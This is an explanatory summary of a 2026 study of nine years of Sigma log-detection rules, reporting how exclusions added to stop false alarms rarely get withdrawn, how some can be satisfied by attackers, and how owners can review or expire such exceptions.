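An exception added to prevent false alarms can be right at first and become harmful later, for instance when a program changes or an attacker learns to exploit it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studies nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. Sigma's maintainers often deal with false alarms by adding exceptions, called exclusions, that stop a rule from raising an alarm in certain circumstances.

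In 2022, for example, one rule raised an alarm when someone deleted important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer. Upgrades to Microsoft's security software also deleted such tasks and caused false alarms. A maintainer stopped these by making the rule ignore every account whose name ends in "$", which Windows uses to mark machine accounts. This also made the rule ignore any other deletion by such an account.

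Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 8,234 revisions and counted 1,642 that added exclusions and 304 that withdrew them. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Their explanation is that people usually review a rule because it raises alarms, and an exclusion stops the alarms that would have prompted a review.

Maintainers did not appear to prioritise the most important exclusions. Of 71 exclusions in rules that were the collection's only defence against a particular attack technique, 63 were still in force at the end of the study. Exclusions in rules with alternatives lasted about as long. Attackers could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's path or name without special privileges, for example by giving a malicious program the right file name.

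The counts come from software that classified each revision, and the software makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked 120 of its decisions by hand, which gave a precision of 83% and an estimated sensitivity of 91%. The sensitivity is uncertain because the researcher checked only 15 of the 5,861 revisions in the largest group where the software had found no change to the exclusions. Even if the software had been right about all 15, it could still have missed about 1,000 added exclusions in that group. The researchers also note that most of the errors they know of make the imbalance look smaller than it is.

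Old exclusions are not necessarily bad, and the study did not measure how many real attacks the exclusions hid. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest first reviewing the 12% of path-based exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. The 18% that are narrow and require special privileges can stay as they are.

An owner who adds exceptions to a detector, or lets an auditor dismiss whole groups of alarms, can keep recording the suppressed alarms and have people regularly check a random sample of them. Each exception can also have an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone reviews recent cases and renews it.
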